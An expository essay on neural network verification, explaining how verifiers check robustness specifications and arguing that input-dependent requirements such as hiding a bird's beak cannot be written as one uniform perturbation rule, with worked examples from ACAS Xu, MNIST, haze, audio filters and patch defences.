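# Context-dependent specifications in neural network verification

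## What a verifier is asked to prove

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a trained neural network behaves acceptably on every input in a stated set. The set is usually infinite, so the network can't be tested on every input. A program called a verifier takes the network and a specification, which defines the input set and the acceptable outputs. It then searches for a proof that the network meets the specification, or for an input on which the network fails.

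A verifier usually checks a network on a set of inputs defined by a rule that does not depend on what the input shows, such as all versions of a photograph in which each pixel is slightly lighter or darker. In a context-dependent specification, the set varies with the content of the input. *Talking with Verifiers* (Elboher, Peleg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bird classifier that should still name the right species when the beak, which covers different pixels in every photograph, is hidden. Such requirements are difficult to handle because of the form in which verifiers accept specifications.

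### A condition on inputs and a condition on outputs

For the purposes of verification, a network is a function f that turns a list of n numbers into a list of m numbers. In an image classifier the n numbers are the brightnesses of the pixels and the m numbers are scores, one per class. The class with the highest score is the network's answer. A specification consists of a precondition P, which is a test on inputs, and a postcondition Q, which is a test on outputs. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write the property to be proved as

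for all x: if P(x) then Q(f(x)).

A specification does not constrain the network's output on inputs that fail P. Most specifications are therefore quite limited, but a proof of full correctness is out of reach because, as Albarghouthi (2021) points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat. People can still write down particular properties that a decent cat recogniser should have. Albarghouthi agrees with those in the field who think that finding the right property is harder than proving it.

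A verifier attacks the property from behind. It searches for a counterexample, meaning an x for which P(x) is true and Q(f(x)) is false. The search can end in three ways:

- The verifier finds a counterexample, and the property is false.
- The verifier establishes that no counterexample exists. The property then holds for every x that satisfies P, including all the ones nobody thought of trying.
- The verifier gives up, because it ran out of time or because its method was too coarse. This "unknown" carries no information about the network. The property may be true or false.

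A counterexample is easy to check, since anyone can feed it to the network and look at the output. A claim that none exists is harder to check from outside, and verifiers have bugs like other software. To deal with this, the organisers of the field's yearly contest require that when two tools disagree, the one claiming a violation must produce an input that causes it (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) warns that many verifiers reason about exact real numbers while the deployed network rounds at every step, so a proof in exact arithmetic doesn't strictly carry over to the deployed network.

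One concrete question of this kind, with one network, one numerical region of inputs and one output condition, is a query.

### Local robustness, worked for one image

The property that researchers have studied most is local robustness: small changes to a given input should not change the network's answer. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) define it for a single input x and a tolerance, here written ε:

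for all x′: if ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, then f gives x′ the same class as x.

The expression ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change in any one coordinate. The precondition therefore allows each pixel to change by at most ε, and the images that satisfy it make up the perturbation set of x.

A handwritten 7 from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. Albarghouthi uses a tolerance of 0.1, so a pixel of brightness 0.50 may take any value from 0.40 to 0.60. A pixel of brightness 0.95 may take any value from 0.85 to 1, the maximum brightness. Together, the intervals for all the pixels form a 784-dimensional box containing the original image.

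Each pixel can vary independently within the tolerance, so the box contains every pattern of faint speckle that stays within that tolerance, as well as lighter and darker copies of the 7. The postcondition is that the score for 7 remains higher than each of the other nine scores. A counterexample is any image in the box for which another digit scores at least as high as 7.

The formula does not refer to the correct answer. If the network had misclassified this 7 as a 1, local robustness would require it to classify every input in the box as a 1. The proof is therefore useful only for an image that the network classified correctly.

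Verifiers read such a query from a text file in a format called VNN-LIB, with the network in a separate file. Shortened, the query for the 7 looks like this:

```
; a pixel with brightness 0.50 in the original image
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(assert (>= X_0 0.40))
(assert (<= X_0 0.60))
; ... three such lines for each pixel up to X_783 ...
```

; the ten scores
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
; ... and so on up to Y_9 ...

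; some other digit scores at least as high as 7
(assert (or (and (>= Y_0 Y_7))
            (and (>= Y_1 Y_7))
            ; ... one line for each remaining digit ...
            (and (>= Y_9 Y_7))))
```

The last part looks reversed because the file describes a counterexample, not the property. If a verifier reports that the constraints are unsatisfiable, it has proved the network robust on this box, whereas "satisfiable" means a counterexample exists.

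With three lines per pixel, the file runs to more than 2,300 lines, for a property that takes one line of mathematics. Cordeiro and colleagues complain about this. The numbers 0.40 and 0.60 apply only to this image of a 7, so another image needs another file, as does another value of ε. One benchmark in the competition tests networks that recognise traffic signs. Ladner and colleagues report that it uses three images for each of three networks and five tolerances for each image, which makes 45 query files. A short script can write them all, since the rule is the same every time.

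The box can be wider in some directions than in others, and a pixel whose lower and upper bounds are equal stays fixed. In a benchmark for VGGNet-16, a large image classifier, some queries let a single pixel vary and others let all 150,528 input values vary. A verifier will therefore accept a query about one small patch of a picture, provided that someone specifies which pixels to vary. In the VGGNet-16 benchmark, a random number generator chose those pixels.

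### Inputs whose coordinates have names

For some networks, the right coordinates are easy to choose. The oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, comes from a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes that matched sensor readings to advice, and they explored replacing it with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five measurements and produces five scores, one for "clear of conflict" and one each for a weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right turn. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

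Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. Property 3 covers an intruder that is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. In that situation the network must not advise "clear of conflict". The precondition is one line per measurement:

| Measurement | Condition in property 3 |
|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
| Direction of the intruder | within 0.06 radians of straight ahead |
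| Intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own | at least 3.10 radians (π would be exactly opposite) |
| Own speed | at least 980 feet per second |
| Intruder's speed | at least 960 feet per second |

This is also a box, but a person who understands aircraft defined it to cover a kind of encounter, and it isn't centred on a recorded example. Some situations need more than one box. Property 6, for example, covers a distant intruder on either side of the aircraft, so its precondition joins two ranges of angles with an "or".

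The 2017 results included all three kinds of answer. Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, proved property 3 for all 42 networks they tried, in a little under eight hours of computing. Property 8 requires the network to advise "weak left" or "clear of conflict" when the vertical separation is large and the previous advice was "weak left". Reluplex found an input for which the network gave neither, so the property was false. Reluplex ran out of time on property 7, which allows the intruder to be at any angle, on any heading and up to 60,760 feet away, and so leaves a very large region to search.

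A table of customer data is just as convenient. Elboher and colleagues describe a credit-scoring model whose third input is the applicant's age, with the requirement that "the credit decision should not change for applicants younger than 50". One natural reading is that the decision must stay the same when an applicant's age varies below 50 and the other inputs are fixed. On any reading, "younger than 50" becomes a single inequality on x₃. (Elboher and colleagues write x₃′ ≤ 50, which also includes applicants who are exactly 50.) The same inequality works for every applicant because age is always in the third column.

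Photographs and recordings have no columns with fixed meanings. A pixel's number gives only its position in the frame, so pixel number 20,000 may show a beak in one picture and a branch in the next. Similarly, the sound of a siren may begin two seconds into one recording and nine seconds into another.

### How verifiers find the answer

Verification algorithms fall into two families, and the way both work explains the form that preconditions take. Most of the networks being verified alternate between weighted sums and a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0.

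Exact solvers turn the whole network into a list of constraints. A weighted sum is already a linear equation. A ReLU has two linear pieces: either its input is positive and passes through, or its input is negative and the output is 0. Once the solver has chosen a case for each ReLU, only linear equations and inequalities remain, and the simplex method, a standard procedure for such systems, can decide whether they have a common solution. With 300 ReLUs, as in each ACAS Xu network, there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or roughly 10⁹⁰. Reluplex delays splitting into cases for as long as it can, and it finished checking property 3 with 52,080 case splits across all 42 networks. But Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete, and no known method for such problems is fast in every case. The precondition goes into the same list of linear constraints, so it must also be linear,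 which means a box or, more generally, a polyhedron, a region with flat faces.

Bound propagation gives up exactness for speed. It passes the whole input region through the network layer by layer, computing lower and upper bounds on each value. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5. The difference lies between −0.1 and 0.3, so the ReLU could be active or inactive. The method then bounds the ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line joins the points (−0.1, 0) and (0.3, 0.3), and the lower one passes through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1, as in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026). Once every ReLU is bounded this way, the method can bound the score for 7 minus a rival's score from below by a weighted sum of the pixels. This sum is easy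 to minimize over a box by taking the low end of the interval for each pixel with a positive weight and the high end for each pixel with a negative one. If the minimum is above zero for all nine rivals, the proof is complete. Otherwise the answer is unknown, because the straight lines also allow values that the network never produces.

Strong verifiers, including the leading tools in the 2026 competition, combine the two ideas. When the bounds are too loose, they cut the input box in half, or split an undecided ReLU into its two cases, and compute bounds again for each part. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes this scheme, called branch and bound, which in principle continues until the verifier has proved every part or found a counterexample in one of them.

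Most of these tools can use a set of images with some other shape only after it has been enclosed in a box. The MetaRoom benchmark does this for a camera that shifts or turns very slightly in a room, using the lowest and highest values that each pixel takes during the movement as the bounds. A proof for that box covers every camera position within the range. A counterexample is less informative, because the box also contains images that no camera movement could produce, and the verifier may have found one of those.

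## Why one rule for all inputs cannot express the property

The pixels that must change to hide a bird's beak differ from one photograph to the next. Elboher and colleagues conclude that current specification languages can't state the beak requirement, because those languages need a property "defined uniformly for all inputs". They are right that something is missing, but "uniformly" can mean more than one thing. On the most literal reading the claim is false, because a verifier will accept a query about one particular bird's beak.

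Even the ordinary ε-box depends on the input, since the box around a handwritten 7 contains different images from the box around a 3. The set of inputs to be checked is usually written as a function of the original input x. It is Ω(x) in *FAME* (2026), which uses verification to explain networks' decisions, and S(x) in the thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025). Only the rule for building the set is the same for all inputs, so the question is which rules can produce the right set for every bird.

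### Three kinds of rule

The simplest rule has one fixed set of changes, Δ, and adds each of them to whatever input comes along:

S(x) = {x + δ : δ in Δ}

Results with a pixel below 0 or above 1 are excluded because they aren't valid images. For the ε-box, Δ contains every list of n numbers between −ε and ε. Δ can also treat pixels differently. If every δ in Δ is zero except at the first 400 pixels, only those pixels can vary, but they are the same 400 in every image.

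A fixed transformation is more flexible. It consists of a function T, such as a rotation or a change of brightness, and a range Θ of settings, such as all angles from −5 to 5 degrees:

S(x) = {T(x, θ) : θ in Θ}

*Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare et al., 2026) defines geometric perturbations as dependent on the input. Rotating two photographs by the same angle changes the same pixel by a different amount in each, so no fixed Δ could describe the rotation for both.

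Covering part of a picture also fits this form. *OccRob* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) studies a T that places a rectangle of a given size at position θ = (a, b). If the position falls between pixels, T blends the rectangle's colour into the pixels it partly covers. *OccRob* builds this T from a few extra network layers and attaches them to the front of the classifier, so the combined network takes the rectangle's position, size and colour as its inputs. The verifier then gets an ordinary box again, with only a handful of coordinates if the rectangle has a single colour.

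Neither kind of rule depends on what the picture shows. The beak property needs one more ingredient, a function g that returns the location of the beak in x:

S(x) = {T(x, θ, g(x)) : θ in Θ}

T now changes the pixels that g(x) picks out and leaves the others alone.

T(x, θ, g(x)) depends only on x and θ, so mathematically it is another fixed transformation with a complicated formula. It differs from a rotation in whether anyone can write that formula down, since a rotation takes only some trigonometry. If beaks were always the only orange things in a photograph, g would be a simple colour test, and the beak property would be a slightly odd fixed transformation. But real beaks come in many colours, and so do the branches and flowers around them, so a simple colour test can't reliably pick out the beak.

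### No single set of changes fits two birds

A short proof shows that a fixed Δ cannot express the property. Suppose photographs A and B have beaks in different places, so that some pixel i belongs to A's beak but not to B's. "Hiding" a beak here means that its pixels may take any brightness from 0 to 1 while every other pixel keeps its value. Suppose also that one Δ produced exactly the right set for both photographs.

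1. The right set for A includes a copy of A in which pixel i alone has changed. Δ must therefore contain a change δ that is non-zero at pixel i and zero everywhere else.
2. The rule adds the same δ to B, which gives a copy of B in which pixel i has changed.
3. Pixel i isn't part of B's beak, so this copy doesn't belong in the right set for B. The assumption was false.

If pixel i in A is neither completely black nor completely white, Δ must contain both a slight lightening and a slight darkening of it. At least one of these changes keeps pixel i in B between 0 and 1, so the limit on pixel values cannot exclude B + δ for both.

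A transformation in which θ alone decides which pixels change has much the same problem. A value of θ that puts the rectangle over the beak in A puts it over the same part of the frame in B, where there may be a wing or a branch.

### A two-pixel example

The problem is easiest to see with two-pixel images. Images A = (0.5, 1) and B = (1, 0.5) both show a bird, but the beak is at pixel 1 in A and at pixel 2 in B.

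The first network answers "bird" if the two brightnesses add up to at least 0.8. It meets the beak requirement because hiding the beak changes A to (t, 1) and B to (1, t), for some t between 0 and 1, and both sums are at least 1.

The second network outputs "bird" if pixel 2 is at least 0.4. It classifies both original images correctly but violates the requirement on B, because hiding B's beak can produce (1, 0).

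A good specification would accept the first network and reject the second. With two pixels, there are only a few uniform ways to decide which of them may vary:

| Which pixels may vary | Sum at least 0.8 | Pixel 2 at least 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | accepted | accepted |
| Pixel 1 on both images | rejected, on B | accepted |
| Pixel 2 on both images | rejected, on A | rejected |
| Either pixel, one at a time | rejected | rejected |
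| Both pixels at once | rejected | rejected |
| The beak of each image | accepted | rejected, on B |

None of the first five rows matches the last one. The good network fails every rule that lets something vary. For instance, when pixel 1 varies on both images, B can become (0, 0.5), whose sum is only 0.5. The network also fails the ε-box rule, because covering every possible brightness of A's beak requires ε = 0.5, and the box around A then also contains (0, 0.5).

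The rule in the second row rejects the good network and accepts the bad one. The bad network ignores pixel 1, so it can't fail when only pixel 1 varies. A verifier could correctly prove that the bad network satisfies this rule, and the user would still have learned nothing about B's beak.

### Proving something stronger

The rows that let more pixels vary than necessary are still useful. If the network gives the same class to every input in a set S′, then it gives that class to every input in any subset S, because those inputs are also in S′. We call this the monotonicity lemma.

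A proof that holds for a set of inputs also holds for every smaller set inside it, and verification researchers often use this fact. Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation*, divide an image into groups of pixels and let an attacker change up to k of the groups, each by at most ε. An exact treatment needs a yes-or-no variable for every group, which slows the search. So they replace the attacker's set with a larger one that has no such variables, in which any number of groups may change as long as the changes add up to at most kε. The larger set contains the original because k changes of at most ε can't add up to more than kε. A proof on the larger set therefore covers the real attack, and it took less than 3% of the computing time of the version with the yes-or-no variables. Das and colleagues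 study the same idea inside the network. If a verifier has already proved that a region of values at some middle layer is safe, and the bounds for a new query fall within that region, it can stop there without working through the remaining layers.

One way to apply the lemma to birds is to hide every region that might be a beak. If photographs are 224 × 224 pixels, the input size of VGGNet-16, and every beak fits inside a 20 × 20 square, the square can be in 205 × 205 = 42,025 positions. A network that keeps its answer no matter which of these squares is covered also keeps it when the covered square contains the beak. Guo and colleagues define robustness to occlusion this way, with a rectangle of fixed size and every position allowed.

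This uniform rule implies the beak property but doesn't express it, because a 20 × 20 square can also cover the patch of wing that separates one species from another, or most of a distant bird. A network that fails in those cases may still identify the species when only the beak is covered. The lemma shows only that safety on the larger set implies safety on the smaller one, so when a proof on the larger set fails, the smaller set may be safe or unsafe. A counterexample in which the square covers the wing doesn't show which. A 10 × 10 square would reject fewer good networks, but it wouldn't cover the larger beaks, so a proof would no longer guarantee the property for birds that have them.

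The stronger property also takes more work to verify. A verifier that checked the 42,025 positions one at a time, at one second each, would need nearly twelve hours for a single photograph, while checking only the beak would take one query. Nakagawa et al. and Guo et al. both designed their methods to avoid this enumeration.

The more loosely a larger set fits the attack, the fewer samples can be verified. On one network, Nakagawa and colleagues verified 91% of the samples with the set described above, while existing methods verified at most 70%. The existing methods used perturbations that spread across the whole image, although the attack they were meant to cover is confined to a patch.

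### What a single query can already say

Verifiers can accept a query about a beak, because a query gives each pixel its own pair of bounds. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) makes this explicit by writing out the first version of VNN-LIB as a single formula. A query that hides one particular beak sets the bounds to 0 and 1 for the beak's pixels and holds all the others fixed.

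The yearly competition has included queries of this sort for some time. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the VGGNet-16 benchmark, with randomly chosen pixels, and another from Collins Aerospace, whose networks estimate the remaining useful life of an aircraft component from 400 to 800 sensor values. The Collins robustness queries let between 2 and 16 of these values vary by 5% to 40%. A script generates the queries around points picked at random from the test data.

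Elboher and colleagues don't dispute this. They call the query "a standard local robustness property" once someone has located the beak. Their method relies on this, because it automates finding the beak and leaves the verifier unchanged. Their complaint therefore applies only to the rule. A verifier can check any set of pixels it receives, but the specification doesn't define which pixels to choose for the next photograph.

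A VNN-LIB 2.0 query can refer to X[0,2], the value in row 0 and column 2, but the grammar that Roy and colleagues define allows only literal numbers in the brackets, so nobody can write X[beak]. The assertions also cannot contain "for all", so every image still needs its own file. A thousand bird photographs would need a thousand files, and even if every file were correct, none would state the general requirement they all came from.

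Some languages let a user write the rule once for all inputs. In an example from Alberti and colleagues, the specification loads a dataset, fixes ε at 0.01 and requires a robustness condition to hold for every sample. The rule is uniform because the same ε applies to every input.

### The formula with a mask

The missing part can be written as a function m, called a mask, that returns one tolerance for each pixel of an image. The general property is then

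for all x, x′: if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ mᵢ(x) for every i, then f(x′) = f(x),

where f(x) stands for the class that the network assigns and not for its list of scores. Different choices of m give the different rules:

| Mask | What the property says |
|---|---|
| mᵢ(x) = ε for every pixel | the usual box, the same size around every image |
| mᵢ(x) = cᵢ, numbers fixed in advance | one fixed region of the frame may vary |
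| mᵢ(x) = 1 on the beak in x and 0 elsewhere | the beak may take any appearance |

In the two-pixel example, m(A) is (1, 0) and m(B) is (0, 1). The first two choices in the table can't produce both, because neither depends on x.

If a picture has no beak, the mask is zero everywhere, and the formula only requires f(x) = f(x). If someone fixes x to be one particular photograph, then m(x) becomes a list of known numbers and the formula shrinks to the kind of query that verifiers already accept. (Whether any specification language can state the full formula, with x left open, depends on how it treats m.)

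With a constant ε, x′ lies in the box around x exactly when x lies in the box around x′. The beak mask can break this symmetry because it depends on the input. If the beak has vanished from x′, m(x′) may mark nothing, so x′ can be a permitted version of x without x being a permitted version of x′.

Some context-dependent requirements are not masks. One example from Elboher and colleagues is "The emergency siren is detected even if drilling noise is louder". The permitted change is to turn up the volume in the stretch of the recording where the drilling occurs, which fits the form T(x, θ, g(x)) with θ as the volume. A mask over the same stretch would also allow every other distortion of the sound up to the tolerance. By the monotonicity lemma, a proof for the mask would still cover louder drilling if the tolerance is wide enough, but it would again establish a stronger property than required.

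### A correct mask is a beak detector

The notation m(x) names a function without defining it. Anyone with a correct m could use it to recognise beaks, because a photograph shows a beak exactly when mᵢ(x) is above zero for some pixel i. Writing an explicit formula for m is therefore at least as hard as writing one for recognising beaks, and people train networks because they can't do that.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) proves a similar result about distances. It considers a distance between images that agrees with human judgement, meaning that any image is closer to every image of its own class than to any image of another class. With such a distance, a classifier could store one labelled example of each class and assign each new image the class of the nearest example. The nearest example would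 always be from the right class, so the classifier would never make a mistake. Building such a distance is therefore as hard as building a perfect classifier.

Experiments by Tramèr and colleagues suggest that an image's content matters even for plain robustness. They tested a network for handwritten digits that was guaranteed, on 87% of the test images, to keep its answer under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. They altered digits within that limit, trying to make people see a different number. The network agreed with human labellers on 60% of the images altered by a program and 12% of those altered by hand. The guarantee was valid, but some images within the limit showed a different digit, and the network should have changed its answer on those.

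A smaller ε would exclude the other digits, but the right value varies because the smallest change that turns one digit into another depends on the image. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns that "setting a consistent radius across all of the data may be difficult", because some pairs of digits are easier to confuse than others. In the notation above, even ordinary robustness would ideally use mᵢ(x) = ε(x), a tolerance that depends on what the image shows.

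Even with a perfect beak mask, the requirement would be impossible to meet for some pairs of images. If two species differ only in their beaks and are photographed in the same pose against the same background, covering both beaks with the same grey patch makes the pictures identical, so no network can name both species correctly.

### An earlier statement of the problem

The difficulty predates the beak example. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and colleagues, 2018) surveyed the properties that researchers had tried to verify or test. Besides robustness, the many properties it listed include monotonicity (an applicant with a higher income and otherwise the same details should do no worse), fairness, assumptions about where the inputs come from, behaviour over time, and properties of the training algorithm.

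In the survey's formula for local robustness, an attacker looks for a change δ that belongs to a set Δ, is smaller than a bound β, and moves the network's output into a set of target outputs. The survey notes that the target set can depend on the input x, for example "every class except the correct one", but the formula lacks this dependence for Δ and β. The version for all inputs puts "for all x" in front and keeps β fixed.

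The property in the survey closest to the beak property is what Seshia and colleagues call semantic invariance. Someone sorts all possible inputs into groups that mean the same thing, and the network must give a single answer within each group. For example, a car detector's answer shouldn't change when objects in the picture move or change size. The definition is general, but it assumes that the groups already exist. The survey says only that examples are typically specific to a domain, so someone must still decide which photographs belong in the same group.

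Seshia and colleagues consider a formal specification "very hard, if not impossible" to write for a network whose task is to imitate human perception. One alternative is to specify the system that contains the network. For a car with automatic emergency braking, the requirement is that while the car is moving, its distance to any obstacle stays above a minimum. This requirement is precise and doesn't mention pixels, but it applies to the car rather than the network. Seshia and colleagues had earlier derived constraints on the network's inputs from such requirements, but they say these constraints guide the search for counterexamples and don't amount to a specification of the network.

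Their other proposal comes much closer to the beak. Describe a scene by a list s of meaningful facts, such as which cars and pedestrians are present and where they are, and let a function R render the scene as an image. The network should then satisfy

for all s, s′: if s is similar to s′, then f(R(s)) is similar to f(R(s′)).

For birds, one entry of s could record whether the beak is visible. The rule "this entry may change and the others may not" is the same for every scene. It becomes context-dependent only after R turns the scene into pixels, because R determines where the beak appears. Like the mask formula, this formula compares two inputs. Seshia and colleagues class such requirements as hyperproperties, which nobody can check from a single input and its output.

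In a simulator, R is the graphics program, and the list s is known because someone entered it. A photograph of a real bird comes with neither R nor s. Seshia and colleagues called the work on such scene descriptions "very preliminary" and said much remained to be done on describing the scenes, rendering them, and how both relate to the network.

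## The case for keeping uniform perturbation sets

Checking whether an image belongs to a uniform perturbation set takes only arithmetic. An altered picture of the handwritten 7 is in the ε-box if none of its 784 pixel brightnesses differs from the original by more than ε. Two people who check this will always agree, and neither has to trust a trained model. They can check a counterexample by running the network once and making the same comparison. If the set depended on a trained beak detector, they could still disagree about whether the detector had found the beak.

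Results for ε-boxes are also easy to compare. The largest ε that a network withstands on an image is a single number, which a binary search can find, as Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen point out in *Maximal Robust Neural Network Specifications via Oracle-guided Numerical Optimization*. Different teams can also run their verifiers on the same networks and query files. For example, Afzal, Akshay and Gupta (2025), in *Verifying rich robustness properties for neural networks*, took the networks and query files for their 8,870 test problems from four years of the verification competition.

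Uniform perturbation sets also suit cases where an attacker can slightly alter any pixel of an image file, because such an attacker need not limit the changes to one part of the picture. A specification that covered only the beak or only the background would miss attacks on the rest of the image. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021) built the tool described in *DeepCert* because they found ε-boxes too narrow, but they still consider these boxes particularly useful for identifying potential attacks.

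The ε-box is only the simplest uniform rule. Much of what people want to specify about weather, lenses, microphones and stickers can also be expressed by a rule that does not depend on the input's content.

### Haze, echoes and shifted time

DeepCert models haze by mixing every pixel with a fixed haze colour c:

x′ᵢ = (1 − ε)xᵢ + εc

At ε = 0 the picture is unchanged, and at ε = 1 it is a single colour. With white haze (c = 1) and ε = 0.4, a dark pixel of brightness 0.10 becomes 0.46 and a medium one of 0.50 becomes 0.70. An ε-box wide enough to include this hazy picture would also include a huge number of heavily speckled ones, which the haze rule excludes because one number changes all the pixels together. For a given picture, xᵢ and c are known, so the formula is linear in ε, and Paterson and colleagues could add it to the verifier Marabou as ordinary constraints.

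They also model contrast, as (xᵢ − 0.5ε)/(1 − ε) clipped to [0, 1], and blur, as a weighted average of neighbouring pixels. They tested both only at particular settings and proved nothing about the settings in between. A proof for contrast looks within reach, because substituting s = 1/(1 − ε) turns the formula into 0.5 + s(xᵢ − 0.5), which is linear in s, and a few ReLUs can do the clipping.

Testing and formal verification gave different results for one picture of a truck. Paterson and colleagues used a binary search to find the lowest haze level at which a network misclassified the picture, and got 0.365. The verifier Marabou found an error at 0.0723. The network classified the truck as a car at that level and at 0.15, correctly as a truck at 0.18, and as a bird at 0.365. A binary search assumes that the answer changes only once, so it can miss errors at lower haze levels. Such cases may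 be rare, as the two methods agreed on all 30 traffic signs that Paterson and colleagues checked both ways.

On one sign, the two networks also ranked differently under haze than under ε-box perturbations. The first network failed at an ε-box tolerance of 0.002 and the second at 0.006, but the first withstood haze up to 0.62 and the second only up to 0.53. Someone who used the ε-box results to choose a network for a foggy road would have picked the one less robust to haze on that sign.

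*Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (2019) had already used OccRob's method of attaching layers to the front of the classifier for other changes, such as shifts in colour and lighting. The method could certify ranges of change two to three orders of magnitude larger than those obtained by converting the same changes into a standard distance-based set.

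Duong, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, apply the idea to sound filters, motion blur and distortions of time with a tool called VeriS. Take a recording of four samples, x = (1, 2, 3, 4), and an echo filter that turns it into (1, 2.5, 4, 3). VeriS introduces a single number z between 0 and 1 for the strength of the echo:

x′ = x + z · (filtered x − x)

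At z = 0.5, the recording is (1, 2.25, 3.5, 3.5). The formula is one network layer with input z, weights (0, 0.5, 1, −1) and biases (1, 2, 3, 4). VeriS places this layer in front of the network under test, and the verifier receives a one-dimensional box, 0 ≤ z ≤ 1. The tightest ordinary box around the same recordings would also contain (1, 2, 4, 4), which no echo strength can produce because the third sample reaches 4 only when the fourth is 3.

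Time distortions are harder. VeriS shifts each moment by its own offset, multiplied by z, and fills in values between samples by interpolation. The interpolation formula contains absolute values, which verifiers bound poorly, so VeriS rewrites |k| as ReLU(k) + ReLU(−k). It also merges some layers. The verifier solved 947 of the 1,944 time-distortion problems with these two changes and none without them.

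Duong and colleagues report that VeriS "successfully verifies 78%" of 5,508 problems covering spoken keywords, heart recordings and images. That figure includes counterexamples. According to their tables, the verifier proved 3,529 properties (64%), refuted 760 and ran out of time on the rest. They also tried the older approach of enclosing all the filtered versions in a box, which proved none of the 3,564 filter and blur problems, while VeriS proved 2,582. They acknowledge that their boxes may not have been the tightest possible, so the comparison probably overstates VeriS's advantage, but the echo example shows that even the tightest box includes recordings that don't belong.

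Because it has only one z, the set is limited to a single filter at various strengths and doesn't cover every filter of that kind, as Duong and colleagues acknowledge.

They also found counterexamples for 174 of the 288 heart-recording problems in which the filter could reach full strength, and they explain that filtering alters heart signals considerably. If a cardiologist would no longer read the same rhythm from the filtered trace, some of the networks' 174 changes of answer were reasonable. The rule doesn't depend on what the trace shows, so the results can't settle whether the cardiologist's reading would change.

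### Stickers in every position

Someone with a roll of tape can completely change a few pixels of a traffic sign but can't slightly change all of them. Guo and colleagues show a 70 km/h sign that a network classifies as 30 km/h after a change to a 5 × 5 pixel square. In the usual patch threat model, the attacker picks one rectangle of a given size and gives its pixels any values.

Checking every position is the right requirement here because the attacker decides where the sticker goes, so a context-dependent specification would add nothing. For the beak, checking every position was a wasteful substitute for knowing where the beak is.

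As before, the difficulty is the number of patch positions. In *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*, Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2021) found that many of the proofs for separate positions overlap. They first verified an ε-box with ε = 0.1 around a handwritten digit. A 2 × 2 patch isn't inside that box, since its pixels can take any value from 0 to 1. But after the network's first layer, the bounds for 61% of the patches they sampled lay inside the bounds for the box, and after the fifth layer, 83% did. For those patches, the verifier can reuse the proof for the box. Das and colleagues later found that reuse works much better for some networks than for others. If different patches leave different ReLUs undecided, a stored region that covers them all is usually too loose to verify, and reuse is unlikely to save any time.

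A guarantee can also come from changing how the classifier is used. The PatchCleanser defence runs the classifier on many copies of the image, each with a different part masked, so that at least one mask hides an adversarial patch wherever it is. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) applied it to traffic signs with patches covering 2.4% of the image. With two normally trained networks, PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of the test images, because the networks misread partly masked signs. Mask-aware training raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0%, while accuracy on clean images with the defence switched on fell by 0.6 and 2.4 points. The guarantees hold whatever the patch shows, but at least 40% of the test images have no guarantee, and each image requires 666 runs of the network.

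### A different condition on the output

One can also keep the ε-box and change what counts as a failure. Afzal, Akshay and Gupta give the example of an image of a horse that a network recognises with 86% confidence. When each pixel may change by up to 16/255, the network classifies one altered version as a deer, but with only 24% confidence, compared with 20% for "horse". Ordinary local robustness treats this the same as any other violation.

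They define several alternatives:

- Relaxed robustness ignores wrong answers whose confidence is below a chosen threshold.
- Strong robustness requires the network to stay confident in the original class, as well as keeping its answer.
- Smoothness requires the confidence in the original class to stay within a fixed margin of its starting value.
- Top-k robustness requires the k highest-scoring classes to remain the same.

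Confidence is hard for verifiers to handle because it isn't linear in the scores. The confidence in a class is e raised to that class's score, divided by the sum of the same expression over all classes. If the top score leads the second by a gap g, the sum contains at least those two terms, so the confidence is at most 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ). For this to reach 80%, the gap must be at least ln 4, or about 1.39. The verifier can therefore use linear conditions to search for an input on which some wrong class leads every other class by at least ln 4. If there is none, no wrong answer in the box has a confidence above 80%.

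A counterexample to the linear version is weaker evidence. With ten classes, the other nine logits could all be 1.39 below the highest, which would give the top class a confidence of 31%. Running the network on the counterexample shows its actual confidence.

These conditions combine many "and"s and "or"s, which most verifiers handle badly, so Afzal, Akshay and Gupta encode them in extra layers at the end of the network. Suppose the condition is that several expressions e₁, e₂, … are all at most 0. Because a ReLU is never negative, the sum ReLU(e₁) + ReLU(e₂) + … is 0 exactly when this condition holds, so the verifier only has to compare one number with 0. For nested conditions, they chain such sums together and accept a tiny error. Existing verifiers need no changes to handle the extended network, and the experiments included a network with 138 million parameters. As expected, a higher confidence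 threshold gave more proofs and fewer counterexamples.

All of this leaves the perturbation set unchanged and relies on the network's confidence to decide which mistakes matter. That confidence can be low for a clear image or high for an unclear one.

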